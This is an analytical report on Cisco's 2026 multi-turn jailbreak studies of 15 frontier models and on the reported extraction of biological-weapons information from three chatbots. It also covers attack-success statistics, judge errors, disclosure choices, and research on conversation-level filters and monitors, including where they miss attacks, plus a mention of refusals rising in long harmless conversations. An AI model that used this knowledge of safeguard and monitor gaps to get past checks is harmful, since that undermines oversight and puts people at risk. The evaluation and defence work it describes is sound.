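| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
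| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Grok with reasoning off had the highest multi-turn rate, the 88 per cent that news coverage repeated in July. That is far above the median for the 15 models, which was 16.2 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6).

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but its multi-turn rate was more than twice as high. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had multi-turn rates of 12.18 and 12.61 per cent, about half the full model's rate. Perhaps a more capable model is better at producing what the attacker wants once it stops refusing. But Anthropic's models don't fit that explanation well, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly higher rate than Opus 4.5.

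Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn attack success rate by 44.83 percentage points and its single-turn rate by about 10. This is the study's cleanest comparison, because Cisco ran the same tests on the same model and changed only that setting. A company that builds a chatbot on Grok could double its exposure by leaving reasoning mode off, a choice its users never see. Cisco knew of no public benchmark or model documentation that recorded an effect of this size.

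The attacker's general approach mattered much less than the choice of model. Cisco compared five approaches, and their average success rates across all models ranged only from 20.04 to 29.89 per cent. Within each approach, success rates against the most and least resistant models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

Cisco also wrote in its blog post that the gap between the two rates tended to be wider for models from companies that publicly emphasize capability than for models from companies that emphasize safety. Cybersecurity Dive called this one of the study's most significant findings. The evidence for the link is thin, because Cisco gave no measure of what a company emphasizes and studied only five companies. The gap also varied widely within xAI, from 54 points for Grok with reasoning off to 19 with it on, though the company's priorities were presumably the same in both cases.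 None of the five companies immediately answered Cybersecurity Dive's requests for comment.

Developers have since replaced most of these models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a later test of safeguards against high-risk misuse, found a similar divide between companies. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

### How precise the rates are

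Conley and Chang calculated a margin of error for each model with a standard formula. If *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of attempts, the 95 per cent margin on either side is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate, *p* is 0.2468 and *n* is about 466. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2468 × 0.7532 / 466), which is about 0.039, or 3.9 points, so the true rate is probably between about 21 and 29 per cent. The margin for GPT-5.4's single-turn rate is 0.7 points, because the rate is lower and Cisco sent over four times as many prompts.

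The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Cisco made almost five attacks per conversation, and attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. They therefore provide less information than the same number of unrelated attacks, so the real margin is wider. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for grouping made the margin about three times as wide on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only a tenth wider on another reading test. Researchers still typically report the uncorrected margin, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for this kind of analysis.

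Survey researchers have a simple correction, which *GYROval* (2026) sets out. They multiply the variance by

1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the average number of attempts in a group. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if outcomes in a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The margin grows by the square root of this factor. Cisco did not publish ρ, but *m* is 4.8, so the possible margins for GPT-5.4 are easy to work out:

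| Correlation within a conversation (ρ) | Margin for GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.9 points |
| 0.2 | 5.2 points |
| 0.5 | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 8.6 points |

In the last row, each conversation counts as one observation, so the margin is based on 97 conversations instead of 466 attacks. Even then, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would be at least 16 per cent, far above its single-turn rate of 2.74 per cent. The large differences in Cisco's results are not due to chance.

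Many of the small differences between models could be due to chance. Six models had multi-turn rates between 11.16 and 13.53 per cent, and each rate has a margin of error of about three points before any correction, so their order means little. Claude Opus 4.6 did five points worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. That difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant if all the attacks were independent, but not if there were a correlation of 0.1 within conversations.

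Comparing two models question by question, as Miller recommends, might distinguish them better. This usually gives a narrower margin of error because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Cisco used the same prompt banks for every model but published only a separate margin for each.

### Whether a conversation is only more attempts

As in the November study, some of the increase could come simply from giving the attacker more chances.

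Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attacks have this flaw. They liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. In one comparison, the researchers gave their own method 392 attempts at each request and a rival method only one. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

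Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, 50 times each, with its replies set to vary widely. At least one reply counted as a successful attack for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study using the same requests, the best of 17 specialized attack methods had reached 88 per cent, although the two teams used different judges. Yang and colleagues similarly found in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) that automated multi-turn attacks did roughly as well as repeated single-turn ones.

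Cisco's figures allow a rough check that Conley and Chang did not carry out. The second column below gives the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts at each model's single-turn rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, this is 1 − (1 − 0.0219)⁵, or 10.5 per cent. The last column gives the number of independent attempts that would produce the multi-turn rate Cisco measured.

| Model | Five attempts, calculated | Multi-turn, measured | Attempts needed to match |
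|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 87.6% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.2% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 74.6% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.7% | 16.20% | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.5% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 87.5% | 7.89% | 0.2 |

For four of the eight, including both Claude models, the calculated and measured rates are within two points of each other, so five single-prompt attempts could have worked about as well against them as a conversation. GPT-5.4's measured rate is 11.7 points higher than its calculated rate, a difference too large to attribute to chance even with the widest margin above. Cisco emphasized that GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold in conversation, but the rise is slightly less than twofold when compared with five single-prompt attempts.

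The choice of five attempts is only illustrative. Conley and Chang do not give the average number of turns in an attack, and Cisco's conversations in the November study averaged five to ten. With ten attempts, the calculated rate for GPT-5.4 would be 24.3 per cent, almost exactly what Cisco measured, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 19.9 per cent, well above its measured 11.16. Whatever number is used, some models resist conversational attacks better than repetition would predict, and others resist them worse.

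The calculation also wrongly treats every prompt as equally likely to succeed. If 2.74 per cent of prompts always worked on GPT-5.4 and the rest never did, the rate after five attempts would still be 2.74 per cent. Repeating Cisco's prompts would probably give a rate between that and 13.0 per cent, so the table likely overstates the effect of repetition alone. In tests by Chouldechova and colleagues, a model's average success rate on one attempt stayed at around 20 per cent under different settings, but the rate after 49 attempts varied a good deal, depending on how the successes were spread across requests.

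All three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts, by between 26 and 35 points. More attempts can't make an attacker less successful, so something else must have differed between the two tests. Cisco used separate sets of prompts for the two tests and deliberately included single prompts with high success rates. Those prompts may have been unusually effective against Amazon's models, while the attacker in conversation may never have sent anything similar. Conley and Chang take the Amazon results as evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things. They may be right, but the results also suggest that the prompt sets differed in difficulty, which could explain part of the gap for every other model too. A fairer test would use the same requests in both formats and allow the same number of attempts.

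Studies with other designs have found smaller effects. Conley and Chang cite work by Singhania and colleagues in which models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns than after one, whereas Cisco found four- to ninefold increases for the OpenAI, Claude and Gemini models in the table.

### What counted as one attack

It is not entirely clear what Cisco counted as a multi-turn attack. Conley and Chang define it as "an interactive attempt" in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which seems to mean a whole exchange from first message to last. But they also write that the data mark success on each "attacker-response" record, which could mean a single message and its reply. The figure of 4.8 attacks per conversation fits either reading.

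How to interpret every multi-turn rate in the study depends on whether an attack was a whole attempt or one message and reply. If it was a whole attempt, about a quarter of attempts against GPT-5.4 succeeded, and the comparison with five repetitions is reasonable. If it was one message and reply, about a quarter of turns succeeded. Persistence would then explain none of the difference from single prompts, since both rates would be for a single message. The share of conversations with at least one success would also be higher, up to about 74 per cent if the turns were independent.

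The first reading is more likely. In the November study, Chang and colleagues paired 96 harmful aims with five approaches, for 480 combinations per model. The May study has about 97 "conversations" per model with almost five attacks in each, for a total of 466 attacks per model. It also has about five attacks per model in most subject categories. These numbers would make sense if a "conversation" in the May data was a harmful aim and Cisco tried each of its five approaches on it once, though Cisco has not confirmed this.

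### Filters, prompts and judges

The rates describe how the base models behave, and Conley and Chang state that the rates do not apply to finished products. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that "guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" and that the base model limits how safe any product can be.

The extra layers help more on some subjects than on others. Anthropic's filters for chemical weapons stopped most automated attacks in the company's 2025 tests, but developers do not have comparable filters for every topic. A base model's rate may therefore be a poor guide to how a product handles requests about pathogens, though a fair one for hate speech.

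Cisco may also have measured some filters unintentionally. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley describe the same approach, testing models without added safeguards, in their introduction to Cisco's public leaderboard. They warn that some cloud providers apply built-in filters that customers cannot turn off, so the results may reflect both the model and the filter. If Cisco had no exemption, the biology filters on Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer interfaces could have been active for any biological requests in its tests.

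Cisco chose the prompts partly because they were difficult, especially on sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the rates higher than they would be in ordinary use. Conley and Chang caution against reading them as estimates of how often harm occurs. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11 per cent, for example, is not the chance that a random malicious user will succeed.

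The study also relied on earlier decisions about which attacks had succeeded. Conley and Chang did not judge the outcomes again, and they give no figures for how often the judges agreed or how many decisions people had reviewed. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors can distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate will on average be

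*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so one appears to have a rate of 60 per cent and the other 46 per cent.

False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. A judge that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless replies would give a perfectly safe model a rate of 2 per cent, close to the single-turn rate of Claude Opus 4.5. The ninefold and fivefold increases Cisco reported for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 start from rates of this size, so they depend heavily on the judge. A judge may also make different mistakes with different companies' models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated judges often mistook safe answers in a style peculiar to Claude 2.1 for harmful ones.

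### Results by subject

Across all 15 models, multi-turn success rates by subject ranged from 3.70 per cent for bomb threats to 61.33 per cent for murder. The rate was 48 per cent for branded content and 50.67 per cent for forest exploitation. An overall rate therefore combines very serious requests with others that few people would consider as serious as building a weapon. Conley and Chang do not give a separate rate for biological weapons in their discussion of these results.

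Even if they had, it would reveal little about any one model. Cisco ran about five attacks per model in most categories, so each result could only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. A model that resisted all five might still be quite weak, because one that failed 45 per cent of the time would resist five independent attacks about one time in 20. Conley and Chang recommend treating these results as suggestions for further testing. Combining all the models gives 75 attacks for most of the subjects they discuss. That is enough to show that murder was an easier subject for the attacker than bomb threats in this set of prompts, but not to show how ChatGPT or Claude would respond to either.

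Single-turn failures were concentrated in a few subjects. Hate speech had the highest rate, 27.53 per cent, followed by profanity at 26.46 and specialized advice at 23.18. Three kinds of prompt template also succeeded much more often than the rest, the best of them 37.50 per cent of the time. Developers could perhaps lower their single-turn rates substantially by working on these weaknesses first, but the multi-turn results suggest that this would not necessarily make the models safer in conversation.

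### Three recommendations

Conley and Chang recommend reporting a separate multi-turn attack success rate for each of the five approaches with every new model. A model with a low average may still do badly against one approach, and an attacker needs only one that works. Cisco's own per-approach figures have wide margins of error because they rest on fewer than 100 attacks per approach for each model, but a developer could easily run more.

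They also propose repeating the tests on the three subjects and three prompt templates with the highest single-turn rates whenever a new version of a model comes out. If any of these rates rose by more than three points, the company could hold the release for review. They chose three points because the largest margin for any model's overall single-turn rate was 2.11.

That margin is for all 2,006 prompts, but each subject has only a fraction of them. A subject with 100 prompts and a success rate of 25 per cent would have a margin of 8.5 points. A change of three points would then often be noise, and the rule would hold back many models that had not become worse. With two independent samples, a tester would need about 3,400 prompts on that subject for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 28 per cent. Using the same prompts for both versions would reduce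 the number, but probably not to 100.

The last recommendation is to review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. Eight of the 15 would qualify: both Grok configurations, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and the three Amazon models. The rule would flag GPT-5.4, whose low single-turn rate is misleading, but also Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. It would pass a model that failed 60 per cent of the time in both tests. The rule is more useful for checking whether single-turn scores are informative than for measuring safety, so a buyer would also need a limit on the multi-turn rate itself.

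Conley and Chang point out that the risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act both call for robustness tests, but neither specifies whether the tests should use single prompts or conversations. A developer could therefore report only single-turn results and still claim to have tested its model against attack. SiliconANGLE suggested that such results might not satisfy a strict reading of the rules.

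### Cisco's commercial interests

Between its two studies, Cisco expanded the range of products it sells for testing and protecting AI models. In February 2026, Cisco (2026) announced that AI Defense would offer adaptive multi-turn testing and filters that monitor AI agents in real time. In March, Cisco (2026) launched a self-service version with multi-turn testing on the same day as its public leaderboard. In the blog post about the May study, Cisco argues that if no base model is safe in conversation, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", and says that the findings are meant to inform products such as AI Defense.

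The argument for outside safeguards is sound, and AI developers make it too. But Cisco benefits if customers believe that every model is dangerously weak and that developers' own tests are inadequate. Cisco also chose the prompts and decided what counted as a success. Other researchers cannot fully check its work without the prompt bank and the transcripts.

Cisco also has ties to several of the companies it tested. Anthropic (2025) named Cisco Investments among the participants in its $3.5 billion funding round of March 2025. Cisco's investment group also took part in xAI's $20 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). Cisco's *Shields up* describes the company's work with Anthropic on the Mythos Preview model and its access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The results do not obviously favour the companies in which Cisco has invested,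 since Anthropic's models were among the most resistant but xAI's Grok had the worst result.

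## July 2026: what was made public about the biological-weapons tests

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 25 July that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The news came two months after Cisco published its study of closed models. Cisco does not appear to have published its own account of the tests, so the public record consists of the Journal's report and other outlets' summaries of it.

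The most detailed account of the tests, in The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, is only a few sentences long. The researchers got past the safeguards of all three chatbots within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's research on AI threats and security, said that nothing can completely protect a model from a user who is persistent enough.

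Most of the coverage was about ordinary users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* and Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) do not mention Cisco. Neither does the AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*. CybersecAsia mentions the tests without naming Cisco and gives the number of turns as "about five" rather than the stricter "within five".

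Some outlets made the result sound stronger than The Next Web's description supports. The headline of Vivek (2026), *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, goes on to describe the chatbots "coughing up bioweapon recipes". A recipe is a set of instructions, but The Next Web mentions only "information about biological weapons", which could mean anything from textbook biology to practical guidance. It also reports that experts in biology and terrorism judged some of ChatGPT's answers to ordinary users to be dangerously accurate, but it mentions no such review of the answers Cisco obtained.

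### The 88 per cent figure

The Next Web's headline continues, "Attack success rates hit 88%." Because this immediately follows a claim about bioweapon queries, it suggests that up to 88 per cent of attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded. The article gives a range of 8 to 88 per cent for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, but does not specify what the attackers asked for.

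Those numbers almost certainly come from the May study, which covered many kinds of harm. It tested 15 models from the same five companies, and its multi-turn rates ran from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a separate set of biological tests had produced the same range. An Amazon model had the lowest rate and xAI's Grok had the highest, so neither figure is for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

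The May study gives no figure for biological weapons that could replace the 88 per cent. In the text, Conley and Chang give multi-turn rates for six subjects, none of them biological weapons. Their main chart of results by subject shows only those with the highest rates, the lowest of which is 41.33 per cent. The 88 per cent is also unlikely to be one model's result on a single subject, because most of those results are based on five attacks, which can't produce that figure.

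The first half of the headline also overstates the evidence. The July tests, as reported, involved three chatbots. The May study found weaknesses in all 15 models, but not specifically on biology. Neither shows that no AI model fully resists bioweapon queries, although that may well be true. Cisco may have the data to settle the question, since its public leaderboard includes biological weapons among its multi-turn categories.

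### What the coverage leaves out

The outlets do not report which versions of the chatbots Cisco tested. OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-5.6 only 16 days before the Journal's story, so the researchers may have used an older model. The version matters even more for Claude, because Anthropic's biology filters did not cover every model. Getting past the refusals of Claude Haiku 4.5 would be much easier than getting past the filters on Fable 5.

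It is also unclear whether Cisco used the finished chatbots or the developer interface. The names suggest the finished products, but journalists often use "ChatGPT" or "Claude" to mean the underlying models, and the May study measured base model behaviour. If the researchers used the ordinary apps, they got past every real-time safeguard that a member of the public would face. If they used the developer interface, they may have faced fewer safeguards.

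The outlets also do not give the number of attempts or failures. The Yeshiva World's *AI WARNING* comes closest, reporting that "many requests were blocked" while some conversations produced worrying information. It does not separate the researchers' attempts from those of ordinary users.

It is hard to know how much the conversation contributed without a comparison with single prompts. A chatbot might have given the same information if the researchers had asked their last question first. Cisco ran single-turn tests in both of its published studies, so it may have run them here too.

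The coverage does not identify who judged the answers. It could have been a biologist, a security researcher or another language model. An answer that alarms a security researcher may be wrong, or may contain only information that a student could find in a library.

The outlets do not report whether Cisco warned the companies before the story appeared. Security researchers often report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they go public. If Cisco did this, the weaknesses may have been fixed by the time the story appeared. Otherwise, other people might still have been able to exploit them in late July.

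None of the three companies appears to have commented publicly on Cisco's biological tests. According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them for safety before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. This was a general defence, and Pearl does not connect it with Cisco. It is also compatible with Cisco's result, because OpenAI could identify a user and ban the account after ChatGPT had already answered.

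### What can be inferred from "within five turns"

One successful conversation proves that a chatbot's safeguards can fail, but not how often they do. Cisco reportedly had at least one with each of the three chatbots. The table shows how many conversations a tester would need for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming that conversations are independent and equally likely to succeed.

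| Success rate per conversation | Conversations needed |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A person typing by hand might give up long before 299 conversations, but software can easily run that many. If Cisco made about 466 attempts per chatbot, as in the May study, it would probably have succeeded at least once against any chatbot that failed more than about 0.6 per cent of the time. The result is therefore consistent with safeguards that fail in anywhere from one in 150 such conversations to half of them. It also can't be used to rank the three chatbots or to judge whether a later version is better.

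The five-turn figure is also ambiguous. Cisco may have ended every conversation after five turns. It may have let the conversations run and reported only the quickest successes, so that a typical one took much longer. Or every success may have come within five turns without any limit, which would be the most worrying possibility because it would mean that the safeguards failed quickly whenever they failed. The Next Web concludes that "five turns is enough to crack the guardrails". That is true of the successful conversations, but the figure doesn't account for unsuccessful ones or any time the researchers spent preparing.

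Chang's statement about persistent users is easier to defend, but it reveals little about these particular chatbots, because a safeguard will eventually fail for someone who can keep trying, whether it fails once in a thousand conversations or every other time. In practice, the risk depends on how many attempts a user gets. A low failure rate can be much more useful if the company notices the attempts and bans the account. Cisco had been more cautious in May, when it described its warning that no closed model in the study was safe in conversation as "a claim about the current state of the closed-model frontier", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

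There is little reason to doubt that Cisco succeeded, even without the details, but the size of its result is unknown. The Next Web reports that by 2024, internal testing had already shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. Anthropic's paid testers have also gotten several detailed answers past its specialized filters, which is harder.

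### For and against withholding the details

Cisco had good reason not to publish the conversations. A full transcript would show readers how to get past the safeguards and would contain any dangerous information the chatbot had supplied. The same approach might work on other companies' models, including some Cisco never tested. Such weaknesses can be slow to fix, as Anthropic found with its own filters.

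Scientists who test chatbots have made similar choices. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared some of his conversations with The New York Times but considered information in others too dangerous to share. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman described a disturbing exchange with a model that an AI company had hired him to test, but *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests* does not name the company.

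Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check the result and have to trust Cisco, which sells protection against this kind of attack. Biologists who haven't seen the answers can't judge whether they were accurate or useful. Other researchers can't repeat the tests on newer models to find out whether the safeguards have improved. A developer that never received the transcripts may not know what to fix.

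Most of the missing facts, such as the number of attempts, the type of interface and the qualifications of the judges, would be of little use to someone planning an attack because they do not explain how to get past a safeguard. Cisco published model names, numbers of attempts and margins of error in May. Anthropic has reported how many queries its testers sent and how many serious attacks they found, even for filters against biological weapons.

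The security company Mindgard was more open about a similar finding. It told the BBC that in July it had got past the safety limits of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Vallance (2026) reported in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* that Moonshot was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. Mindgard was able to disclose these details without publishing any dangerous answers.

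Naming a vulnerable version carries some risk, because attackers then know which model to target. Cisco could reduce that risk by withholding the name until the developer has fixed or withdrawn the model. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the delay need not be long.

The chatbots' answers are harder to deal with, because readers can't assess them without seeing them. Cisco could show the transcripts in confidence to biologists with no stake in the outcome, and publish only their verdict and how far they agreed. This would address the biggest uncertainty about whether the chatbots revealed anything dangerous, though it would not let everyone repeat the tests.

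Cisco already promotes careful record-keeping in its commercial testing. In November 2026 it announced that its AI Defense product would use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to help plan attacks on customers' AI systems. Chang and Varakantam (2026) promise "full auditability" and a named operator for each test in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*. These controls apply to customers' tests, so they do not show what records Cisco kept in July. The arrangement also makes Anthropic both a supplier to Cisco and one of the companies whose safeguards Cisco tested, which is another reason for someone independent to examine the transcripts.

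## What five turns show about checks on single messages

Cisco's July result appears to show why checking one message at a time isn't enough. A sequence of messages can reveal a purpose that no single message does. For example, someone might ask which week the family next door is away, whether the house has an alarm, and whether the back gate locks. A neighbour who heard all three questions would be suspicious, but one who heard only one probably wouldn't be.

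This is a good argument for having filters check whole conversations. But the benefit depends on how much each message reveals on its own, and the failures in Cisco's tests may not have been filter failures.

### How evidence adds up over five messages

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 has a harmful purpose, and that each of five messages is three times as likely to occur in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. Before anyone reads a message, the odds of a harmful purpose are 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies the odds by three for each message. After *n* messages, the odds are

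3ⁿ to 9,999

One message raises the chance of a harmful purpose from 1 in 10,000 to 0.03 per cent. Five messages raise the odds to 243 to 9,999, a chance of about 2.4 per cent. A filter that assesses each message separately never gets beyond 0.03 per cent, because it starts from the original chance each time. Reading the whole conversation provides far more evidence, but about 41 of every 42 users flagged on that evidence would be innocent.

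Even in a harmful conversation, the five messages will rarely all suggest harm. Suppose the three-to-one ratio comes from a feature that appears in 60 per cent of messages in harmful conversations and 20 per cent of messages in harmless ones. The table shows how different rules would perform on a million conversations, 100 of them harmful.

| Flag the conversation if the feature appears in | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Harmful share of flags |
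|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any message | 99 | 672,253 | 1 in 6,793 |
| At least three of the five | 68 | 57,914 | 1 in 849 |
| At least four of the five | 34 | 6,719 | 1 in 200 |
| All five | 8 | 320 | 1 in 42 |

The first rule needs only a filter that checks each message separately. It stops nearly every harmful conversation, but also two-thirds of the harmless ones, which no company would accept. The other rules need a filter that tracks the conversation. They cause far fewer false alarms, but the strictest misses 92 of the 100 harmful conversations.

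These figures assume that every message adds independent evidence, but in practice the evidence overlaps. Five questions about the same virus may provide little more evidence than the first, since a student with an innocent reason for asking the first probably has the same reason for asking the rest. If five messages contain only as much independent evidence as two, the chance of a harmful purpose rises to 0.09 per cent, or about 1 in 1,100.

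The same arithmetic applies to real filters. The system Anthropic described in January 2026, which checks a reply together with the conversation, flagged 0.05 per cent of real queries. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, four out of five flagged queries would still be harmless.

### What filters gained from longer sequences

In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters detect more when they read more of a sequence. Their test concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and covers harms such as data theft and sabotage, not biology. Each of its 2,653 tasks combines a harmful aim with steps that look legitimate individually. The researchers gave four guard models, which are safety filters built from language models, the text of the first step alone and then added the later steps.

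| Guard model | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.11% | 11.61% | 22.04% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.30% | 5.28% | 11.46% | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.36% | 3.58% | 9.52% | 15.30% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.87% | 3.51% | 10.32% | 16.21% |

The best guard model flagged 6.6 times as many tasks when it had all the steps, but still missed nearly three-quarters of them. The three Qwen models did about equally well on the full text despite their different sizes, so Feng and colleagues suspect the guard models' training data is the problem.

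The guard models flagged more tasks when they had more to read, but the test doesn't show whether they got better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones. It includes no harmless tasks, so it has no false-alarm rate, and a guard model may simply flag long texts more often than short ones. If Llama Guard had also flagged 6.6 times as many harmless tasks, a flag on the full text would be no better evidence of harm than a flag on the first step.

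The guard models also read only the instructions, not the agent's actions. A separate judge model, which was given both the actions and the harmful aim, classified agents built on one Qwen model as having already done something harmful after the first step in 23 to 34 per cent of tasks, depending on the software that ran them. A real filter wouldn't be given the aim, so harm would be harder to detect. But the gap between the judge's results and the guard models' suggests that harm may be detectable in an AI system's actions earlier than in the user's requests, which is a reason to check a chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages.

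Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, ran 7,525 automated attacks of up to eight turns on four open-weight models, and 69.6 per cent succeeded. They then tested whether Llama Guard 4, a content filter, could distinguish successful attacks from failed ones in the 2,926 conversations that had reached a sixth turn. The probability that the filter would give a successful attack a higher score than a failed one was 0.575 with six turns, 0.522 with five and 0.494 with four. Guessing would give 0.5.

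A score of 0.5 is ambiguous here because both groups consisted of attacks. A filter that rated every attack as equally dangerous would get the same score and be very useful. However, Llama Guard flagged only 24.2 per cent of the successful attacks when given six turns, 8.8 per cent when given four and 4.3 per cent when given two. It missed more when it wasn't given the last turns, where openly harmful material was most likely to appear.

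Ozmen and Majumdar also built a monitor that tracks how a conversation moves between subjects. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its content, then treats each list as a point on the conversation's path. The monitor initially scored 0.99, mainly because failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit and successful ones stopped early, so it was in effect counting turns. When the researchers compared conversations of equal length, it scored 0.61 with two turns and 0.70 with six.

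The monitor picked up a weak early signal that Llama Guard missed. With six turns, a flag multiplied the odds that an attack would succeed by only about 1.7, so it was weaker evidence than a single message in the example above. The researchers trained and tested the monitor on one attack method and did not try it on ordinary conversations, so its false-alarm rate there is unknown.

A monitor can also allow many false alarms by design. *AERIC* (2026) describes one that reads a model's internal activity as it writes. Its threshold lets up to 10 per cent of safe replies trigger an alarm. On one set of openly harmful requests to a Qwen model, it raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens for 64 per cent of replies. If it performed equally well where one conversation in 10,000 was harmful, and its false alarm rate was the full 10 per cent, only about one flag in 1,550 would be correct.

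### Training the model to weigh the whole conversation

Developers can also train the chatbot itself to pay more attention to how a conversation develops. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Before each reply, the trained model lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation so far. It then sets out the best case that the user means well and the best case that the user does not, and scores how plausible each is. Finally, it rates the risk from 1 to 5, and that rating determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or declines.

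The training data came from 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. Miah and colleagues made a separate training example from each turn, so the model also learned to judge unfinished conversations. They tested it with seven attack methods on 120 harmful requests, and measured how often it fully answered harmless requests that sounded sensitive.

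| Defence | Average attack success rate | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR, which reasons about single prompts | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| Miah and colleagues' method | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR, the strongest competing method, achieved much of its safety by refusing harmless requests. Miah and colleagues' method stopped more attacks without increasing false refusals. It also worked against two attack methods absent from its training data, which succeeded only 19.2 and 20 per cent of the time.

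During attacks, the model noted signs of manipulation in 4 per cent of first turns and 85 per cent of seventh turns, while the rate in harmless conversations stayed near zero. This rise is consistent with the argument about sequences. But the seventh turn may be too late, because the successful attacks in Ozmen and Majumdar's study took 3.3 turns on average.

The false-refusal results are less reassuring for biologists, because both tests of harmless requests used single prompts and a biologist may spend an hour on a sensitive subject. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 30 harmless scenarios of 20 prompts each and found that refusals became more frequent as the conversations went on. A long conversation can therefore make a model too cautious as well as too compliant.

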